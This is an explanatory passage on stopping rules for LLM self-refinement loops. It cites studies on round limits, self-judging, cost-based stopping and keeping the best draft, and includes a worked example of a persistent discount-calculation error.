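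A fixed limit of three or four rounds is enough to get most of the improvement in many tasks, but not all. In *LLMs as Packagers of HPC Software* (2025), a model wrote installation instructions for scientific software and repaired them using error messages. It succeeded in 74 per cent of cases by the fifth attempt and 83 per cent by about the fifteenth, with almost no improvement after that. Individual problems vary even more. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B solved one programming problem only on its third repair and failed to solve another in five attempts. A fixed limit is best used to control costs when no other rule has ended the loop.

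Wu and colleagues found in their polishing experiment that edits soon shrank to almost nothing. They suggest stopping when changes stay below a small threshold for several rounds, perhaps also checking that the length is stable. This avoids pointless rounds, but it can't detect an error that the model keeps.

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) gives an example of the problem. A shop takes 20 per cent off a price and then 15 per cent off the reduced price. The model adds the two and answers that the total discount is 35 per cent. The correct discount is 32 per cent, because the customer pays 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of the original price. After a general request to reconsider, the model again answered 35 per cent.

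Suppose a shop's leaflet contains this error and goes through three drafts:

1. "Together, the two discounts give you a saving of 35 per cent."
2. "Together, the two discounts save you 35 per cent."
3. "Together, the two discounts save you 35 per cent."

The latest revision changed nothing and the sentence is clear, but it is still wrong, because a customer who expects to pay £65 for a £100 coat will have to pay £68. Errors also commonly persist unchanged when models revise programs. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, 38 to 49 per cent of the runs that never recovered produced the same wrong program for ten attempts.

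*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) had a model revise an answer and then judge it against the previous version. The loop stopped when the model preferred the old version, or after ten rounds. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to ones revised without a judge 74 per cent of the time. But GPT-4 is also a model and may share the first judge's preferences, so this is weak evidence that the answers became more accurate.

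A model may produce a right answer and still fail to choose it. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini produced eight solutions to each of 86 competition maths problems. At least one was right for 54.7 per cent of the problems, but the model picked a right one for only 41.9 per cent. A model may also score its own revisions too highly, so a judge without outside evidence is a poor guide to factual accuracy.

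The CyberCorrect system combines several of these rules. It stops when its estimate of the error level barely changes, returns to the previous draft when the estimate rises sharply, and chooses the version with the lowest estimated error when the answer alternates. Accuracy was 79.8 per cent with all the rules, 77.1 without the return to earlier drafts and 76.7 without the part that decides when to stop. These gains are modest, and CyberCorrect's developers built the test with GPT-4 and ran it mainly on GPT-4.

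A score from real tests is more useful. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, scored programs by whether they passed tests and how efficiently they ran. Their system always kept the best program so far and continued only if the expected improvement was worth the cost. In a simplified version that looks one round ahead, the rule is to continue if

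value of a full point × expected rise in the best score > cost of a round

Suppose a full point is worth $1 and a round costs 1 cent, roughly the cost for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Hammar and colleagues' experiment. An expected rise of 0.02 justifies another round, but a rise of 0.005 does not. They found that policies that weigh gain against cost in this way were more cost-efficient than earlier rules. The method depends on a trustworthy score, though, and an optimal formula does not make a style score trustworthy.

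The **no-new-evidence rule** ends the loop when the model could correct a factual text only from memory. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) argues that if the critic and the writer have the same blind spots, repeated approval adds confidence without adding independent evidence.

The rule is too strict for problems that a model can check by itself. On the logic formulas, self-correction without outside feedback removed an average of 66 per cent of errors across five models. Another round is worth running if it can test something that the last one didn't. Stav and colleagues also found that changing almost every answer is a warning sign of needless revision. In a word game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell.

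Revising a draft only when it fails a specific check protects text that is already sound, provided the check works. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a program that passed all the official tests but failed one that a system had generated from an unreliable reference solution. Revising the program to pass that test could have broken correct code. ExeCRE reduces this risk by ignoring tests from reference solutions with low reliability scores. A loop that revises text needs similar caution because claim checkers often reject supported claims.

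The benefit of keeping the best draft is clearest where a reliable test already exists. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that had passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when it also received material from another model. Keeping the versions that passed would have avoided all of this damage.

No single score covers everything that matters in factual text. A new draft should replace the old one only if it fixes a specific problem, introduces no new unsupported claims, and keeps the important facts, citations and degree of certainty. If no draft passes after a few rounds, it is safer to return the best one with its doubtful claims marked so that a person can check them against the source.
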